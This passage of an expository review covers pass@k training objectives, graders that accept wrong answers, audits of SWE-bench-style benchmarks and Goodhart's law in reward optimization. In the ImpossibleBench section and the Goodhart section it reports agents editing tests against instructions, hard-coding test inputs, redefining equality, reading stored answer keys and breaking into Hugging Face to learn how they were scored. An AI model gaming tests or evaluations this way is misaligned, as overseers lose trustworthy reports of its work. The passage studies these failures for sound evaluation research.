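Because p is unknown during training, the gradient has to be estimated from a batch of n attempts. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis of Google DeepMind do this by averaging over all subsets of k attempts. Each attempt's reward is k/n times the share of its subsets that contain at least one pass. A passing attempt therefore always gets the full k/n, while a failed attempt gets credit only for the subsets in which another attempt passed.

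With n = 16 and k = 8, if one attempt passes, each failed attempt gets 7/15, or 47%, of the reward for the pass. If eight attempts pass, each failed attempt gets 99.98% of the reward for a pass. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the gradient on average, so for passes and failures only the difference between their rewards matters. With eight passes, that difference is almost zero, as expected from the factor (1 − p)^(k−1).

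*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that the method, which gives credit for failed attempts, sometimes moves the model towards incorrect answers, but confirms that the updates raise pass@k on average. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that the method can overestimate how much better than average an attempt was, and proposes a version in which these estimates average zero.

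Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, for different values of k. They used an easier part of ARC-AGI-1, the set of reasoning puzzles in the table.

| Benchmark | Training target | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| MATH | pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| HumanEval | pass@1 | 37.7% | 61.0% |
| HumanEval | pass@8 | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | pass@1 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
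| ARC-AGI-1 | pass@8 | 26.7% | 44.5% |

On mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 but lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 2 points. On the puzzles, it greatly improved both scores. Training for pass@1 stalled there, and the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles even once, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern on the puzzles. Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. Its pass@1 was no lower than that of a model trained only for pass@1, and its pass@k was higher at every larger k they tested.

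*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the attempts at a task into groups of k and gives every attempt in a group the same score, based on whether any of them passed. A more efficient version draws the groups at random, so one attempt can belong to several. With 32 attempts per task, this gave about the same pass@k as 128 attempts in separate groups. The final version replaces the random groups with an exact formula.

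In one study, training for pass@1 hardly changed pass@k, and pass@1 itself stopped improving after a while. Training for pass@k kept raising pass@k, and pass@1 did not fall. Like GRPO, the study's method divides scores by their standard deviation, so it does not follow the pass@k gradient exactly. For k = 8, the exact gradient gives a task with p = 0.5 about one eightieth of the weight of a task with p = 1/16. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to about a tenth, so the model continues to learn from tasks it solves fairly often. This may help explain why pass@1 did not fall.

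### Whether pass@k is a good objective

Yu argued in November 2025 that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. The gradient formula supports this view. On a single task, the gradient of pass@k is a positive multiple of the gradient of pass@1, so it never points towards a solution that pass@1 training would miss. Pass@k also doesn't reward variety in itself, since on a single task it is highest when every attempt succeeds, even if all the attempts are identical.

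The training signal is also weak on problems where exploration matters most. At p = 0.001, 98% of batches of 16 attempts contain no pass, and a weight of 7.9 has no effect when every reward is zero. When p is high, the weight falls toward zero, although raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would still help a user who sees only one answer.

A model uses the same parameters for all tasks, so the weight training gives each task matters even if it doesn't change the direction of the gradient for any single task. *POPE* (2026) describes how gains on tasks that a model can already solve compete with progress on new ones, an effect called ray interference. Training for pass@k reduces this effect by giving less weight to the easier tasks. It can also preserve variety across tasks. In the example with two methods, the best policy for pass@8 uses the common method about 51% of the time, because that lets it solve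 both kinds of task. Its pass@1 is only about 50%, compared with 60% for a policy that always uses the common method.

The puzzle results show that pass@k can be a better training target than pass@1 even when only pass@1 matters. But the evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results on mathematics and programming show the drawback that the formula predicts. Training on pass@k first and pass@1 later seems most sensible because it addresses the problem at high p, though it doesn't help with tasks on which every attempt fails.

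### What a crossover shows about ability

A crossover shows that the base model solves more of the benchmark's tasks at least once in k attempts than the trained model does. This difference matters if a reliable grader can pick out the correct attempt. But it doesn't show that the trained model has lost all ability to solve the tasks it failed. If a model fails a task 256 times in a row, its probability of success per attempt, p, could still be up to about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

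It also does not show that the base model limits what training can achieve. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, describes pass@k as in effect an upper bound on the solutions that reinforcement learning can reach. The reasoning is that training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces it at least once. That is true of a single training step on a single task, but each step changes the model that makes the next attempts, and training on one task can help with another.

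For example, a task with p = 0.0001 has a pass@256 of 2.5%. If training on related, easier tasks doubled p ten times, p would reach about 0.10, and pass@256 would be almost 100%. We can't tell from the original model's pass@256 whether this will happen. Milletarì and Kundu likewise write that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can do after training.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a much stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. They limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they observed.

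An agent's pass@k can also depend on how many rounds of interaction with tools each attempt allows. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds. This score never falls as k or T grows. An agent that fails all 64 attempts with five rounds each might succeed with ten, so a crossover measured at one value of T may not appear at another.

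## When the grader accepts wrong answers

A grader sometimes accepts wrong work, so a score can rise without the work getting any better. A benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity if a higher score means more of the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately.

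More attempts make a measured pass rate more precise, but they can't make it valid. At large k they can make pass@k less valid.

### The arithmetic of false passes

Let p now be the chance that an attempt is correct, and e the chance that it is wrong but the grader accepts it anyway. The grader then accepts an attempt with probability p + e, so for one task

observed pass@k = 1 − (1 − p − e)^k.

If a system cannot solve a task at all, but the grader has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, the system's observed pass@1 on that task is 2%, its pass@10 is 18% and its pass@100 is 87%.

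The next table shows a benchmark where p is 0.3 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, with e = 0.02 throughout.

| Attempts (k) | Observed pass@k | Tasks with a correct attempt | Share of "solved" tasks with only false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 58% | 49% | 16% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 46% |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts raises the observed score by 35 points, but only about 1.1 of those points come from tasks that the system can solve. On the easier half, false passes stop mattering as k grows, because there is almost always a correct attempt too. On the harder half, every pass is false, and extra attempts add more. If p were well above zero on every task, the share in the last column would eventually fall to zero instead.

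In practice e also varies between tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the data company Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A language model judged attempts at 30 tasks, and by its judgments the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If every wrong attempt had an 8.5% chance of acceptance, ten attempts at an unsolvable task would produce at least one pass 59% of the time. But if all the false passes came from a tenth of the tasks, whose tests accepted 85% of wrong solutions, only about 10% of unsolvable tasks would get a pass in ten attempts. Using an average e in the formula therefore overestimates the chance of a false pass, for the same reason that using an average p overestimates pass@k.

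Rejecting correct answers does less harm to pass@k if it happens at random, because another attempt may be accepted. It does more harm to pass^k, which requires all k attempts to pass. A perfect agent whose grader wrongly rejects 2% of attempts would have a pass^20 of only 67%.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false passes are the more dangerous error in deployment, because a false pass means releasing a broken agent, while a false fail only means a retry. They had a small language model judge customer-service attempts from τ-bench without access to the database. With generic instructions, the judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts. With instructions tuned on attempts whose true outcomes were known, it passed 11.5%. The difference is only three attempts, so it could easily be chance. Even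 the lower rate is far too high for repeated attempts, because 20 attempts at an impossible request would produce at least one pass 91% of the time if the judge's errors were independent.

### Guessing from a short list of answers

An answer key can also accept a right answer that the model reached by luck. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of the OMEGA probability problems, which have only 30 different answers in the test set. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model had a pass@k of 1.

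Picking one of the 30 values at random each time would give a 97% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts, and a pass would be practically certain long before 8,192. A model that reasons well would also get a perfect score at that k, so the score can't distinguish reasoning from guessing.

Dragoi and colleagues recommend Cover@τ because a random guesser's success probability on each problem is only about 0.03, well below any useful threshold. This works when guesses vary between attempts, but less well when a system always gives the same answer. If that answer were correct for a tenth of the problems, the system would score 10% on Cover@0.8 without solving anything. CoT-Pass@K addresses both cases by also grading the reasoning, if its judge is reliable.

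### Why retries can't always close the gap between models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how much retries can achieve with an imperfect grader. They chose solutions using the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, then checked the accepted solutions with much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained no decimals, so they accepted a model's code that also turned decimals into whole numbers.

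Weaker models produced more wrong answers that the grader accepted. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and accepted, and probability e of being wrong but accepted. If a user keeps the first accepted attempt, it is correct with probability p/(p + e), however many attempts came before it. Retries therefore can't raise a weak model's accuracy to a strong model's single-attempt accuracy when the latter is higher than the weak model's p/(p + e).

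Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. If a user stops at the first accepted attempt, these figures imply the following outcomes, as shares of all tasks.

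| Attempt | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later attempts | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Total | 71.6% | 28.4% |

With unlimited retries the observed pass@k reaches 100%, but the user gets a correct solution for only 72% of tasks. From the third attempt on, retries add more wrong solutions than correct ones, because nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. If a wrong solution harms the user as much as a correct one helps, the best limit is two attempts. In the HumanEval data, when the harm was set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted.

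The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, but its height depends on the tests. The simple model assumes that all tests are equally weak, whereas most of the false passes came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues also didn't try to improve solutions after they had passed. A user with a second way to check several accepted solutions could do better than one who takes the first.

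### Tasks that only a violation can pass

Later work found that strong models also produce false passes, but for a different reason. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of coding tasks to contradict the task description. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty tests. No attempt could be both correct and accepted, so p was zero and the pass rate measured e directly.

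GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered result. Some agents edited the tests, against instructions. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, counted how often a function had run to return different results for the same input, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

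More capable models generally had higher rates, the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found, although newer Claude models had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two results are compatible because the false passes on HumanEval came mostly from careless code that happened to satisfy weak tests, while getting around a contradictory test takes some skill.

Retries made the problem worse. When agents could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed, the average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on tasks with conflicting tests.

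These rates describe how models from 2025 behaved when they had no honest way to pass and had access to tests that SWE-bench normally hides, so they do not estimate e for an ordinary benchmark. An agent has less reason to exploit the tests when an honest solution exists. Training or selection that rewards passes can make such exploits more common.

### Tests that reject correct work

The audits of SWE-bench Verified found that graders also commonly reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

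In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a program to read Python type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the description, and any solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

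The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a model often failed, and not to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. A system that failed all of these and passed every other task would score 83.6%, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

Some models pass flawed tasks, which is also a concern. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named "edit_only". The model's reasoning showed that it recalled this parameter from the release notes of Django, the open-source project that the task came from. OpenAI found that the three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. On tasks like these, pass@k may measure how often a model recalls or guesses the expected name.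 Bjarnason and colleagues measured real run-to-run noise on this benchmark, but that noise is in the chance of passing these particular tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted this advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. After AI agents reviewed the 731 public tasks, a researcher made the final judgment that 27.4% were broken. In a separate review, engineers working five to a task marked 34.1% as broken. The best model scored 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of its score must come from broken tasks.

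Tests that check too little can inflate a score. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. A test can also require the wrong behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task whose tests came from a buggy version of the software. The tests pass only if an operator meaning "is not one of" returns false for a value that is absent from the list, so a correct solution fails.

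### Passing the tests and passing review

Even good unit tests check only behavior, and a project's maintainers ask for more. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, using models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

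METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, which turned a 34% approval rate into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 points below their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR's confidence intervals leave out the 68% baseline's standard error of about 7 points, but no plausible baseline would remove the gap.

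Whether these rejections count as false passes depends on what the score is meant to measure. Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. METR points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The result is strong evidence against reading a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve unaided, but it doesn't show a fixed limit on ability.

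METR found little sign of the errors that OpenAI reported. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had submitted one. Many of METR's failed changes were probably wrong. The sample is also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

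FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tries to grade a change by whether a maintainer would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, including style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter version, released in October, in which a solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

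| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 8 points to 22, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Stricter grading may explain part of this, but the tasks changed too. The reference solutions in the new version modify 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. To separate the two effects, Cognition would have to grade the same attempts by both standards.

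### Stronger tests and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to write tests that catch more wrong solutions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, deliberately attacks its graders before release and adds checks to block the attacks that succeed.

Adding tests also creates more chances to reject correct solutions. When Stroebl and colleagues used MBPP+, they excluded 28 tasks on which all the model solutions that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. The main cause was a bug in the code that compared answers. If they had kept these tasks, they would have counted correct solutions as false passes.

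Repairing a faulty task is hard as well. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. To show that a test is too strict, an AI agent has to write a solution that follows the description but differs from the reference in the disputed detail, then run it and confirm that it fails. This is better evidence than an opinion about the test, although a language model still decides whether the agent's solution is reasonable. The usual repair adds the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed both a check for leaked solutions and a second audit.

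Protecting the tests from the agent takes less work. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced exploitation to nearly zero. But agents then did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but didn't prevent the other exploits. ImpossibleBench also let agents stop and ask for human help. On tasks with conflicting tests, this cut GPT-5's exploitation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

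### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know how often a grader errs, they can correct the pass rate afterwards, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Suppose the grader accepts a correct attempt with probability c and a wrong one with probability f. The observed pass rate is then cp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − f)/(c − f).

METR's division by 0.68 is the special case with c = 0.68 and f = 0.

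With Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro, c is 0.76 and f is 0.085, so the formula corrects an observed pass rate of 40% to 47%. The correction also multiplies the standard error by about 1.5, even if the error rates are known exactly. For the best score of 80.3%, the formula gives 106%, which is impossible, so Datacurve's error rates can't apply to that model on the full benchmark. Datacurve measured them on only 30 tasks and on different attempts from the ones being scored, and a model that remembers or guesses the expected details will have fewer correct answers rejected. Evaluators need to measure the grader's errors on the same tasks and models whose scores they correct.

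Even auditing the grader is rarely enough to correct pass@k at large k. Suppose a grader accepts 2.1% of all attempts at a hard task, including every correct one, and an audit estimates that f, the share of wrong attempts the grader accepts, is 2%, give or take one percentage point. The true success rate per attempt, p, could be anything from zero to about 1.1%, so the true pass@100 could be anything from zero to 67%.

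Checking the accepted attempts directly works better, because one confirmed correct attempt is enough to show that a system can solve a task. Reviewers can concentrate on tasks with few passes, where false passes matter most. In the earlier example with p = 0.3 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks would produce about 1,700 accepted attempts. Only about 100 would be on the unsolvable tasks, which would stand out because they averaged two passes each instead of 32. A person who read just those 100 and made no mistakes would bring the observed pass@100 down from 93% to the correct 50%. Reading 100 solutions is feasible for short programs but laborious for changes to large projects. Expert reviewers also make inconsistent decisions, since the maintainers approved 68% of changes that their own projects had already accepted.

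## How a proxy score and true quality part under selection and training

An audit measures a grader's error rate on the outputs that exist at the time. When developers then use the grader's scores to select outputs or train a model, the outputs change, and the error rate can change too.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

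The simplest reason a proxy score diverges from true quality is noise in the proxy, known as regressional Goodhart. An imperfect score combines quality and error, so the output with the highest score is usually overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

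Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors unusual outputs for which the proxy no longer works. If longer answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, the model may give very long answers high scores even when the extra length adds nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports this in some experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem of noise to interpolation and the problem of extreme values to extrapolation. Problems with extreme values are harder to anticipate because the ordinary outputs give no sign of them.

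In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rewrote the instructions of a judge, another model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The software kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to reference scores. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving usable ratings and the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the average reference score than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, and the software chose the placeholder version.

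In the last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, an agent responds to the metric itself. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and had a 100% pass rate, while their real success rate was 68%. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

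### How much of an apparent gain is noise

For the simplest mechanism, the loss is easy to calculate. Let Q be an output's true quality and X the scorer's error, so the proxy score is S = Q + X. Suppose Q and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. Among outputs with score s, the averages of Q and X must add up to s. Swapping Q and X would change nothing in this set-up, so the two averages must be equal:

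average of Q when S = s is s/2.

When true quality Q and error X have equal variance, an output that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average. When the variances differ, Gao and colleagues show that the real share of the advantage is Var(Q)/[Var(Q) + Var(X)]. If the error has three times the variance of true quality, only a quarter of the advantage is real.

The table applies this to best-of-n, with gains in standard deviations of true quality.

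| Outputs to choose from (n) | Apparent gain | Actual gain | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The actual gain is half of the apparent gain but 71% of what a perfect scorer would achieve. These percentages differ because the error also spreads out the scores, which raises the highest score and inflates the apparent gain. Developers who know the variances of true quality and of the error can correct their estimate of the gain, including when they choose among whole systems by benchmark score. The correction doesn't help them choose better, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

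In this model, stronger selection always improves true quality, although each improvement takes many more outputs than the last. If true quality declines as selection gets stronger, the cause must be something other than independent normal noise.

### When very large errors are too common

The errors may have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare but still likely enough to matter. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of keeping only outputs with a proxy score above some threshold.

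In the table, true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second column is for normal errors with the same standard deviation. The third is for errors that exceed x with probability 1/x⁴, for any x above 1.

| Minimum score | Average true quality, normal errors | Average true quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
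| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs once in 10,000 outputs, while a true quality above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. Almost every output with a score above 10 is therefore an ordinary output with a huge error. A minimum score of 3 still selects good outputs, but raising the minimum further brings the average true quality back towards 0, its value without selection.

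Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

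Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores two open reward models gave tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions were close to normal, although one, for random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extremely high score and found nothing that would raise the average much. But sampling and a limited search can't rule out rare, very large errors. A pass-or-fail grader can't make huge errors because it gives only two scores, though it can still accept wrong answers.

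Strict selection can fail to find the best outputs even when the scorer's errors have light tails, if those errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but its errors have a variance of 4 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet an extremely high score nearly always comes from an ordinary output with a lucky error, because exceptional outputs are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. The correct limit is 1, since the better of the ordinary outputs need less luck to reach a high score, but the conclusion is much the same because even the strictest selection doesn't reliably find outputs more than one standard deviation above average.

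### Best-of-n as a measured dose of selection

Best-of-n is convenient for studying these effects because the experimenter can choose exactly how much selection to apply. Researchers usually measure the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of each output's probability after selection divided by its probability before, then average over the selected outputs. The result is in nats and is zero if selection changes nothing.

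Suppose no two outputs have the same score, and let u be the probability that a random output scores lower than a given one. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has a u below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so its density is n × u^(n−1). The density before selection was 1, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) over selected outputs, or log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives

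KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n outputs and the original model's outputs is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many outputs. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 outputs per question to reach 10 nats.

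*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. The formula is accurate for long texts, where the same output rarely appears twice, but it can be far too high when scores are tied. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The formula grows without limit as n increases, while the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

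The same happens with a perfect pass-or-fail grader. Best-of-n then succeeds whenever at least one output passes, so its success rate is pass@n. For a task with p = 0.2, the divergence rises from 1.1 nats at n = 10 to a limit of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Pass@n and the divergence both level off once n is large enough that at least one output almost always passes.

OpenAI's method for estimating the quality of the best of n outputs generalizes the standard pass@k estimate. When N outputs are sorted by proxy score, the output in position i from the bottom has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n. Weighting each output's true quality by that fraction and adding the results gives the average true quality of the top-scoring output over all subsets. When the proxy is a perfect pass-or-fail grader and c outputs pass, the weights of the passing outputs add up to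 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n), which is the standard pass@k estimate with k = n.

With an imperfect scorer, the success rate of best-of-n is lower than pass@n, and the gap measures how often the scorer failed to pick a correct output that was available. In the 2021 Codex results, using the model's own confidence to choose among 100 attempts gave only about a sixth of the improvement over a single attempt that choosing with the unit tests gave.

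The shortfall can grow so quickly that accuracy falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as n increased. Pass@n can't fall, because adding attempts never removes a correct one. So the later attempts must have included wrong answers that scored higher than the correct answers already available.

KL divergence is a poor safeguard against heavy-tailed errors. With the earlier error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴, a score above one million occurs about once in 10²⁴ outputs. If training made such scores occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average score would rise by more than 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0004 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, with a heavy-tailed score, a model can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

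### The first measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used this measure to track how true quality changes as selection or training gets stronger. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they defined true quality as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers from GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

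The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. The score is relative to the original model, so it starts at zero.

For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Both curves are flat near their peaks, so stopping a little late loses little of the gain, but stopping very late can leave the model worse than it was at the start.

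The evidence for the best-of-n curve is fairly strong. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small amounts of training, where it gives an infinite slope.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores were useful for longer. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a 6-billion-parameter model to write the answers, instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, raised the initial quality but hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

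Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Changes unrelated to quality can increase a model's divergence, while a very small but well-aimed change can greatly affect its behavior. The two methods had more similar gold scores when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

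Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extreme values, because independent normal noise would have slowed the rise without reversing it. Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that errors depend on quality fits that explanation. Features that a proxy wrongly rewards, such as excessive length, can also make answers worse if training pushes a model towards them. Neither study tested this directly.

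### Why training overshoots and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of how training on a proxy score can first raise true quality and then lower it. Suppose a scorer gives 3 points per unit of accuracy and 1 point per unit of length, while users gain 3 points per unit of accuracy but lose 1 point per unit of length. Training in the direction that raises the score fastest adds 3 units of accuracy for each unit of length, so users gain 8 points for each unit of length added. Once accuracy reaches its maximum, the score can rise further only through added length, and users lose 1 point for each unit.

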